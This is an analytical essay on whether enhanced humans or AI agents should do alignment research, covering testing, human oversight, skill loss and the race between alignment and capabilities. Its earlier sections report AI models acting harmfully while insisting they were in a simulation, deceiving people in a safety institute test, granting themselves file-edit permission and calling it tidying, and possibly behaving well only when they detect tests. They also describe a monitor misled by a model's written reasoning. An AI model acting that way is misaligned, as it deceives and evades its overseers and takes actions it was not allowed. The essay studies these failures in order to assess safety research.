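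Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It repeatedly said it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't, and its actions changed little as the evidence grew stronger, until the evidence became unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. The company later decided that it shouldn't have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

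The absence of concealment is reassuring but doesn't mean Mythos 5 was candid. The model more readily acknowledged possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of its internal activity also weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

This looks more like human rationalisation than a plot. People also explain away evidence that they should stop, but the fault can still do harm in a researcher. An AI biased towards finding that its safety method works could dismiss signs of failure without any hidden goal, and its report might then mislead everyone who relied on it.

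In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people. The Record reports that the incidents Anthropic had disclosed by then did not involve such deception. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people, which is harder to explain as an honest mistake. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

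More generally, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Testing, inspecting and retraining

Defenders of the AI route can reply that people can investigate a model far more thoroughly than they can investigate a person. In response to the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found the four known incidents again, and no others as serious. It also restarted models from chosen moments with different evidence to see how they would act, which is impossible with a person.

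Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of deception, whereas no comparable test can reveal what a human colleague is hiding. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how an earlier model, Mythos Preview, gave itself permission to edit a file and then described the clean-up as innocent tidying. Researchers found internal activity associated with concealment and strategic manipulation.

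When developers find a fault, they can try to train it out. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that had received more varied alignment training from the same midpoint in training. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 and the other version 2.8. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

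Those are large improvements, but they don't show that the newer models would behave well outside a test. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was fake. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice they are being tested.

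A large number of tests can rule out common failures. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 3,000 passed tests would suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000, while a person's record of passing up 30 real chances to abuse power would only suggest a rate below 1 in 10. But the formula assumes that the tests resemble the situations that matter, and the person's chances were real. If a model can tell tests from real situations, another 3,000 tests may add very little evidence.

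Retraining also makes an AI's character depend on its developers' priorities, so an AI researcher's trustworthiness depends partly on the judgement of ordinary people working under commercial pressure. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises in respecting boundaries. It released a version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable and there were weak signs that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers removing them a mistake.

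### A thousand copies or ten people?

A thousand copies of one AI can do a great deal of work, but they don't provide a thousand independent opinions. If n reviewers each estimate how risky a system is, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ, then their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. As the group grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million copies would be worth only two independent reviewers. The correlations in this table are invented.

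| Reviewers | Number | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one AI model | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Enhanced people from one programme | 10 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| People with varied backgrounds | 10 | 0.1 | 5.3 |

Copies of a model can make the same mistake. In the incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong target in four separate runs. Those runs don't establish how common the mistake was, because Anthropic was looking for runs that had gone wrong. The re-runs also show that a model doesn't always make the same choice in the same situation.

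Some of the errors that copies share may come from the work they have been doing rather than from the model itself. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its incident, without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So a second copy could be a useful reviewer if it hadn't spent hours trying to complete the task.

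Controlling what the reviewer reads would also help. Anthropic tested a monitor based on a different Claude model, Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Using models from several companies should reduce shared errors further, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures across companies, which suggests that some shared errors would remain.

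Enhanced researchers from one programme could share blind spots too, especially if the programme used the same score to choose their genes. But they would have different parents and lives, and some would probably want to prove the others wrong. A programme could preserve these differences by recruiting from several countries and sending people to rival institutions.

AI copies have one advantage, which is that when developers correct a shared fault, every copy of the new version benefits, whereas a mistaken group of people may need persuading one at a time. But one bad change to the training would also affect every copy.

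Deliberate cooperation could be worse than shared mistakes. A human plot can fail because one member has doubts and tells someone, while copies of an AI with a hidden goal might all have the same reason to stay silent. Anthropic found no coordination in the four incidents, but each run involved only one instance, so the incidents provide little evidence about what a large group would do.

### Evidence that could establish trust

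To study enhanced people, researchers could begin by comparing children from selected embryos with siblings from unselected ones. They would measure honesty, compassion and rule-breaking as well as intelligence, without knowing which children came from selected embryos. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,400 children in each group. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation would take only 64, but researchers could discover the harm only after a strong method had been used on those 64 children.

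Once enhanced people became researchers, an institution could give them limited responsibility, keep independent records of their decisions, and see whether they admitted mistakes and accepted correction when doing so was against their interests. Studies of exceptionally able people alive today could provide evidence sooner about gains in ability within the existing human range.

For AI, the best evidence would come from investigators who don't depend on the developer's own account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training and an assessment of the models themselves, but acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided an outside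 assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on that report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but removed nothing.

Outside investigators have since gained better access. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers can now use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews much as employees do. METR is also investigating the four incidents and has access to other transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

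Developers could also test the outside investigators by secretly mixing deliberately misaligned models with sound ones, much as OpenAI planned to check its own tests. Suppose one new model in ten has a hidden fault, and investigators never accuse a sound one. A model they clear then has about a 1% chance of being faulty if they catch 90% of faulty models, and about a 5% chance if they catch only half. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the true risk could be higher.

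Each substantially new model would need its own investigation, and developers now release new models every few months. Evidence about an enhanced researcher would take decades to collect, but it would remain useful for longer because a person's character usually changes more slowly.

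## How much of the research stays in human hands?

Keeping a human in the loop of research can mean that people make the decisions, that they understand the results, or that they keep the skill to carry on without AI. People can lose any one of these and keep the others. For example, a manager can approve a report she can't follow, and many people who can follow a proof could never have produced it.

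In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that all three matter even if AI becomes better than people at research. They would let scientists delegate a task only if the scientific community could still explain, defend and challenge the results, and kept the skills to do so. Accountable people would also have to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The test applies to the community, so no individual has to understand everything.

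### One project, three arrangements

Anthropic gave its agents the weak-to-strong problem, which is to train a strong model well using labels from a weaker one. A researcher who uses AI as a tool on this problem might suspect that a label is wrong if it differs from the labels of similar examples. She asks a model to write code that finds the similar examples, then she reads the code, chooses the settings and runs the experiment. She makes the decisions and understands the result. Her coding might get rusty, but she could still continue without AI, only more slowly.

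In Anthropic's own experiment, people delegated much more. They chose the problem, the measure of success and a rough direction for each agent, and the agents made the hundreds of smaller choices in between. People still understood the research, because they could study the winning methods afterwards. Wen and colleagues had worried that the agents would accumulate tricks that were hard to replicate on other data or models, but the methods' complexity levelled off while their scores kept rising. It is more doubtful that people would keep the skills to do this research themselves. The researchers already had them, but someone who joined the team to supervise agents would get little practice at inventing a method or working out why one had failed.

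Nobody has yet tried the third arrangement, in which agents set their own agenda, on this problem. The agents might decide that weak-to-strong supervision is a dead end, move the computing power to another question and choose their own measure of success. People could keep a veto, but it would be of little use if they couldn't tell which projects to stop. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. They suggest "legibility training", which would also reward agents for work that people can follow. That could help, although an agent might learn to write explanations that are clear but wrong.

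### What outsiders would understand of an enhanced team's work

An enhanced team working without AI would make its own decisions, understand its results and keep its skills. But people outside the team might be no better off than if an AI had done the work. Suppose the team writes a 400-page argument that a design for superintelligence is safe. Other experts can probably follow it if the researchers are about as able as the best scientists alive. But if the researchers are far more able than anyone alive, as Benson-Tilsen's higher goal would require, outsiders might have to accept the conclusion on trust.

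| | Do people decide? | Do people understand? | Could people carry on without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher using tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, more slowly |
| Researcher delegating to agents | They set the goal and judge the result | Yes, if they study the methods | Only while some of them have done the work themselves |
| Agents setting the agenda | They have a veto at most | Only what the agents can explain | Probably not |
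| Enhanced team without AI | The team does | The team does, but outsiders may not | Yes, while there are enough enhanced people |

Heidari and Mohseni think that relying on a human expert is still better than relying on an AI that nobody understands, because the expert is a member of the community who understands the work and whom others can question and hold responsible. This difference is real, since a court can cross-examine an enhanced researcher and an employer can dismiss one. But questioning does little good if nobody can judge the answers. Heidari and Mohseni also want the community as a whole to be able to contest the work, so agreement among ten people wouldn't be enough.

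A team of enhanced researchers could try to teach everyone else, but so could an AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) suggests that agents far ahead of people in a field could be the best teachers that field has had. Making enhancement widely available would help more, because thousands of people outside the team could follow the team's arguments.

### Does AI help weaken learning and skill?

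*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the second, which is the best designed, everyone first tried three easy fraction problems alone. About half then did 11 more with help from GPT-5, which already had the solutions, while the others worked unaided. Finally, everyone did three problems without AI. Among the 585 people analysed, the AI group solved 71% of these last problems and the unaided group solved 77%.

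The first experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it excluded people who had solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass that filter by copying GPT-5's answers. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%. Those who hadn't used it answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, although the groups had done about equally well at the start.

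These sessions lasted around 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so they didn't measure lasting damage. Longer studies have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised students' scores in mathematics practice by 48%, but in a later exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had practised without AI. Students who used a version that gave hints did no better or worse in the exam than those who had practised without AI. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

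The review also covers a small trial closer to alignment work, in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster.

All of this concerns people who are still learning. The main evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI that spots precancerous growths, the doctors found at least one growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to this study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the rate at which the doctors found advanced growths didn't fall significantly. I wouldn't put much weight on this study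 alone.

The evidence that AI can stop beginners from learning is fairly good, but there is only weak evidence that it makes experts forget. A research field could still lose its skills, because experts leave. If 15% of a laboratory's researchers leave each year and their replacements only ever direct agents, 44% of the staff (0.85⁵) will have done the research themselves after five years, and only 20% after ten, even if nobody forgets anything. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that researchers used to acquire judgement through years of smaller tasks under someone who already had it, and agents now do those tasks.

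Supervising AI agents also does little to prepare people to take over from them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply a 1983 idea called the irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. People who approve one request after another also stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, building deliberate pauses into the software and giving people work that maintains their skills.

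A laboratory could also check whether its researchers keep those skills. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and linked them to the entry lists of elite contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that people who use AI alongside practice get through the contests' qualifying rounds, while those who use it instead of practice do not. An alignment team could run a similar test, such as repeating a small project every year without AI.

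### AI as an extension of a person's thinking

A middle position between using AI for odd jobs and handing it the project is to build AI that extends a researcher's own thinking. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal developed with help from people at the start-up Conjecture, is the best-known version for alignment. It concerned language models that had been trained only to predict how a text continues, and not yet to follow instructions. These models drifted off the subject and had no stable goals, which most developers saw as faults to fix. *Cyborgism* instead recommended leaving the models as they were and having a person supply the goals.

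The main example was a program called Loom. A researcher writes the start of a text, and the model generates several continuations, which Loom displays as branches of a tree. The researcher deletes the bad branches, extends a promising one, or goes back and tries again. For the weak-to-strong problem, she might write half a page on why a student model copies its teacher's mistakes, discard seven of eight continuations, and spend the afternoon on an odd remark in the eighth. She has to decide what to keep at every step, so she understands where the idea came from and gets plenty of practice.

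The proposal aimed for a partnership in which "the human is the only one steering". That is hard to guarantee, because a person choosing among eight continuations is limited to the directions those eight offer. *Cyborgism* conceded that its notion of agency was still largely intuitive and that most of the evidence for the method was anecdotal. Its longest example was the pseudonymous researcher Janus's account of working with GPT-3.

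*Cyborgism* also warned that the plan could speed up AI development. Making a model more useful often means making it act more like an agent. Records of people steering a model would be ideal data for training an AI to do the steering. Anyone building more capable AI could also use the same tools, a problem that *Cyborgism* called the proposal's weakest link. It suggested keeping some tools private and abandoning any direction that became too dangerous, but admitted that barriers would probably work less well for more useful tools.

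Agents have since become much better at staying on task, which weakens the practical case for *Cyborgism*. A person reading every branch can't keep up with nine agents working around the clock for five days, at least on problems that can be scored automatically. The approach still makes sense for choosing questions and forming concepts, where speed matters less. Wen and colleagues suggest a version in which researchers keep their own questions and use agents to investigate them, for instance by testing how well an idea would work with a given amount of computing time.

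Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wants something similar for society in general. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*, 2026), he said that people could use AI to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". He rejects the "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments.

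### The dispute of November 2026

That belief became a public argument a month later, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions as saying that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February 2026 of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems could lead research groups and would be "ordering humans" around, which is close to the third arrangement for the weak-to-strong project.

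Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control in public and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also noted that Amodei expects people to want to "stay in charge" of many things, even if that leads to worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken in favor of human control without naming Anthropic.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He also said that people should meaningfully supervise AI that helps build its successors. He accused rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they build. Axios, which had published the disputed article, stood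 by it.

Both accounts could be true. Amodei was describing his own views, which may differ from his employees', and his February remark was about particular tasks, not government. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier statements. His charge against rivals also has some merit, since OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher while its chief executive defends human agency. Lovely's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) objects to the whole industry on the grounds that nobody voted to replace people with machines.

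Alignment research spans both sides of Amodei's distinction. Finding a better way to train on weak labels is a task, but deciding that the evidence is good enough to switch on a superintelligence is closer to governing, because everyone would live with the result. If agents do the research and also decide what counts as enough evidence, they could effectively make that decision even if a person formally approves it.

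### Is control valued for safety or for its own sake?

People may want to keep control for safety or for its own sake. Those who would give it up if they could prove that an AI was trustworthy and better at the job want it for safety. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a laboratory employee, who said that permanent rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo values control for its own sake, objecting that even the hopeful visions leave little room for self-determination.

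Heidari and Mohseni value keeping research in human hands for two reasons. The first is that people who understand a system can notice when it fails, though this would matter less if someone verifiably solved alignment. The second is self-determination, which they think would still matter just as much. Even if an AI could predict an election perfectly, its prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting.

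Safety is reason enough to keep humans involved in most alignment research, since nobody has yet shown that the AI doing the work is trustworthy. But more human involvement isn't always safer. If insisting on understanding every method delayed a careful developer by two years, a careless one might build superintelligence first. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and Heidari and Mohseni accept such uses as long as people keep working on the explanation. The comparison is less reassuring for superintelligence, because doctors could learn from one patient before treating the next.

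Self-determination matters most for questions that research can't answer. Suppose the best estimate is that a new system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. An AI or an enhanced team might calculate that figure better than anyone else, but they couldn't work out from it whether everyone else should have to accept the risk. Ten brilliant researchers don't have the authority to decide that either just because they are human.

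## Would either route help alignment more than capabilities?

Enhanced people and AI systems could both make AI more powerful as well as safer, so either route helps only if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined speeding up everything by the same factor. The same events would happen in the same order, only faster, so nothing important would change. Acceleration matters when it is differential, meaning that some processes speed up more than others.

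### How a faster alignment field could still lose

Suppose that at today's pace, capabilities researchers need 10 years to build a superintelligence, and alignment researchers need 20 years to learn how to make one safe (both figures are invented). If a route speeds up alignment by a factor of a and capabilities by a factor of c, alignment will take 20/a years and capabilities 10/c years. Alignment finishes first only if a is more than twice c.

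| | a | c | Alignment solved after | Superintelligence possible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1 | 1 | 20 years | 10 years |
| Both fields double | 2 | 2 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Alignment gains somewhat more | 3 | 2 | 6.7 years | 5 years |
| Alignment gains much more | 5 | 2 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Capabilities gain more | 3 | 5 | 6.7 years | 2 years |

Suppose capabilities research needs 10 years to build advanced AI, and alignment research needs 20 years to make it safe. If both fields doubled their speed, alignment would be 5 years late instead of 10, so a shorter pause would close the gap. But governments would also have 5 years to agree on that pause instead of 10, and treaties would take about as long to negotiate as before. If capabilities research sped up fivefold, governments would have only 2 years.

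Nobody knows how much longer alignment would take than capabilities. If the ratio is 1.2 instead of 2, raising a/c from 1 to 1.5 would change the outcome. A modest relative gain is therefore worth having, even though it wouldn't be enough in the example.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen adds that building a safe superintelligence would require most of the same capabilities advances as building an unsafe one. Solving alignment early would therefore help only if the people who could build an unsafe superintelligence waited, or used the solution.

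The table leaves out one advantage of speed. Bostrom pointed out that the risk from some dangers, such as nuclear war, adds up for as long as the world is exposed to them. If a superintelligence could remove those dangers, reaching it sooner would shorten the exposure. But it wouldn't make the transition to superintelligence any safer.

### Why smarter people might favour alignment

Bostrom thought enhancement might help more with controlling superintelligence than with building it, because control depends more on foresight and less on trial and error.

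Benson-Tilsen's first essay on enhancement and AI risk, posted under the name tsvibt, relies on the same contrast. He argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, so new ideas help people trying to achieve something good more than they help people who merely want a large effect.

But needing more ideas also puts alignment at a disadvantage in a race with capabilities. If capabilities research needs 10 more deep ideas and alignment needs 50, and enhanced people add ideas to both fields at the same rate, capabilities research will finish first. Enhancement would favour alignment only if it sped up the flow of ideas in alignment by a larger factor than in capabilities. That could happen if today's researchers almost never have the ideas that alignment needs.

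Benson-Tilsen also argues that smarter developers might see the danger for themselves. Someone who has played with exponentials since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and know to be afraid. He accepts that brilliant people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete. Developers might also find it harder to dismiss a warning that superintelligence was too dangerous to build if it came from many people who were clearly more able and better informed. And if millions of very able people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on a superintelligence that might do it.

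Events in 2026 suggest that seeing the danger may not be enough to make developers slow down. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that he did so during an outside assessment which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer who fears superintelligence may keep advancing capabilities because rivals would. Greater intelligence might help developers negotiate a joint slowdown, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to break the agreement.

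Benson-Tilsen's most general argument is a "reversal test", which he credits to Bostrom. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. He says this isn't a proof, and his second essay suggests the reply that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change in either direction could weaken society's control of dangerous technology.

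### Red and Blue research

Benson-Tilsen's second essay, on ways enhancement could backfire, places capabilities research on a spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research applies far more resources to ideas that already work, for example by training a familiar kind of model on ten times as many chips. Blue research looks for new ideas, such as a learning method that needs much less data.

| | Red research | Blue research |
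|---|---|---|
| Main need | Money, chips and electricity | Difficult new ideas |
| Main danger | Most likely to set off an explosion in AI capabilities at any given time | Brings powerful AI closer in the long run |
| Ease of regulation | Easier, because officials can detect large data centres | Harder, because people can do it with ordinary computers and conversation |
| Direct gain from enhancement | Smaller | Larger |

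Blue research depends heavily on ideas, so enhancement would speed it up directly. Benson-Tilsen says there is already far more Blue research than alignment research. Red research would gain less from better ideas, but its money and prestige can attract people who have such ideas.

This complicates the plan to halt AI development and then enhance people. A ban on large training runs would mostly stop Red research. But some enhanced people who grew up during the ban might find ways to build dangerous AI with far fewer chips, which would make the ban harder to enforce. A halt would therefore need to last until alignment was solved, and might eventually have to restrict some theoretical research too.

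The prospect of enhancement could also speed up AI development before any enhanced person started work. Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI companies might hurry for fear that enhanced people would overtake or stop them. A government might do the same if a rival country had enhancement and wouldn't share it.

### Money, feedback and division of labour

Capabilities research can offer high salaries and quick recognition. The benefits of alignment research are spread across everyone and may come much later, so the market rewards it less. Benson-Tilsen notes that people have kept moving into Red research despite many public warnings about AI. Children who grew up knowing about both the warnings and the salaries might do the same.

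Capabilities researchers also get better feedback than alignment researchers. They can see what current models do badly, try a change and measure whether it worked. According to the second essay, most of the important alignment problems appear only in AI far more capable than today's, so experiments on current models reveal little about them.

Capabilities work is also easier to divide among many people. A new training method may work with many model designs and datasets, so one idea gives several teams something to try. Alignment ideas more often show that an approach can't work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that some families of arguments can't settle it, and a newcomer who doesn't know those results will probably waste time on an argument of this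 kind. He isn't sure the comparison is quite right, but if it is, a hundred new researchers would duplicate more work in alignment than in capabilities.

These objections apply less to alignment research on known faults in current models. In Anthropic's experiments, many AI agents worked on such faults in parallel and got quick feedback. The objections are stronger for conceptual research on future systems, where advocates expect enhanced people to be most useful.

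Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment would gain most from extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research could also make good use of people who are only somewhat more intelligent. To see how much this could matter under a normal curve, suppose useful capabilities work takes an IQ of 130 and useful alignment work takes 160. These thresholds are invented, and real research has no such cut-offs.

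| Gain in a group's average IQ, starting from 100 | Increase in people with 130 or more | Increase in people with 160 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |
| 30 points | 22 times | About 720 times |

On these assumptions, a larger gain favours alignment much more strongly. But if both fields need about the same ability, this advantage disappears, and salaries and feedback matter more. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and looking for flaws in one's own work, which a rise in IQ might not improve. Even in the favourable case, the table counts everyone able to do the work, whether or not they would choose to.

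### Would enhanced people choose alignment?

In a comment on the second essay, Wei Dai observed that almost none of the people with IQs above 145 work on the risks of AI. He estimated that there are about 11 million such people and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. He thought their absence could no longer be explained by their never having thought about AI, as it might have been ten years earlier. If intelligence does so little for strategic judgement, enhancement might create harder strategic problems without producing many people who would solve them.

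Another commenter replied that the 11 million figure was too high because it applied an average from the richest and healthiest countries to the whole world. Wei Dai had AI models redo the estimate with national data, and the later versions came to roughly 6 or 7 million, mostly in East Asia. The lower estimate doesn't weaken his objection much, since even 1 million people would be far more than the alignment field has ever employed.

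Suppose 1,000 of those 6 million people, or 1 in 6,000, work on alignment. The 1,000 figure is invented and probably generous. If 100,000 enhanced people chose careers in the same proportions, only about 17 would work on alignment. Seventeen exceptional researchers could still matter a great deal to a small field, but many more of the 100,000 would probably work on capabilities.

Benson-Tilsen replied that this was probably his most important uncertainty. He was still thinking about what strategic judgement would look like after large-scale enhancement, but expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable. He also thought the objection made it more important to influence other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to give enhanced children a healthy intellectual community.

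In his first essay, he answers this kind of objection more generally. He argues that if society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, it has a serious fault, and correcting that fault may itself take more brainpower. This may be true, but it is somewhat circular, because enhanced people could correct the fault only if enough of them first resisted it.

There are better reasons to think that enhanced people might choose differently from today's 6 million. Many able people settled on a career before AI risk was widely known, whereas enhanced children would grow up knowing about it. A scholarship programme could also introduce them to alignment early. If it persuaded 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 6,000, the same 100,000 people would supply 1,000 alignment researchers. Recruitment could therefore matter as much as the size of the IQ gain, and people could test ways of recruiting now with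 exceptionally able teenagers.

### What AI speeds up first

AI is already speeding up capabilities research. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents, working without human intervention, had completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

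The average covers large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The speed of inference code is easy to measure, so a clear score evidently isn't enough to make a task easy to automate.

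Researchers at OpenAI still complained about the agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas. In September, OpenAI had found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote. So agents have begun to contribute ideas to capabilities research, but people still mostly decide what to pursue.

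METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the effect on a whole company. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

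METR was measuring capabilities, so its estimate gives a rough value for c in the earlier example but not for a. If c is 1.9, alignment would have to speed up by a factor of more than 3.8 to finish first.

### Why measurable work comes first

Developers train many AI skills by having a model attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding its successes. This works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI finds clear acceleration on several measures, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Its evidence comes largely from programming and mathematics.

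A capabilities team can measure how well its model does on a test, how much computing power the model needs and whether customers will pay for it. If the team's AI agents give bad advice, the next model will probably do worse than expected, and the team can try something else. Alignment researchers can also measure some things, such as how often a model lies in a known test, but they can't measure whether a safety argument is sound.

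Errors in mathematics can be corrected quickly. OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Researchers are unlikely to find errors in safety arguments so quickly.

AI is therefore likely to speed up capabilities research and the parts of alignment where progress can be measured first. If most of the remaining alignment problems are of that kind, the two fields could speed up by similar factors. But if the hardest ones are conceptual, alignment will fall further behind capabilities even as its researchers publish far more.

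The difference may not last. Capabilities research also involves judgement, such as deciding which promising result deserves an expensive training run. Companies want AI that can handle business strategy, medicine and other work that has no simple score, so they have good commercial reasons to find ways of judging such work. Alignment researchers could use the same methods, but the methods might arrive only after AI had greatly accelerated capabilities research, leaving little time to use them.

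### Can laboratories direct AI labour to safety?

AI companies can decide what their agents work on. Anthropic, for example, could assign 10,000 agents to look for faults in a safety method. This is a major advantage over enhancement, whose advocates can encourage enhanced people to work on alignment but can't make them.

So far, safety has received a small share of the resources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, while research led by AI used about 12%. Some safety work needs little computing power, so 6% may understate the company's effort. There is still room to do more, since raising the share to 12% would double the computing power for safety while cutting everything else by only 6.4%, from 94% of the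 total to 88%.

If progress in each area rises with the square root of its computing power, doubling the computing power for safety research would make that research go 1.41 times as fast and everything else about 3% slower. Alignment's relative position would improve by a factor of about 1.46. That gain is large compared with the slowdown, but it depends on the company having enough good safety experiments to run and enough people who can judge the results.

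Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, and says Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Anthropic has also discussed reserving resources for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Publishing the figures would make a promise to favour safety much easier to check, but companies would need a common definition of safety work. Otherwise, a company could label a project as safety work even if it mainly made the company's product more useful.

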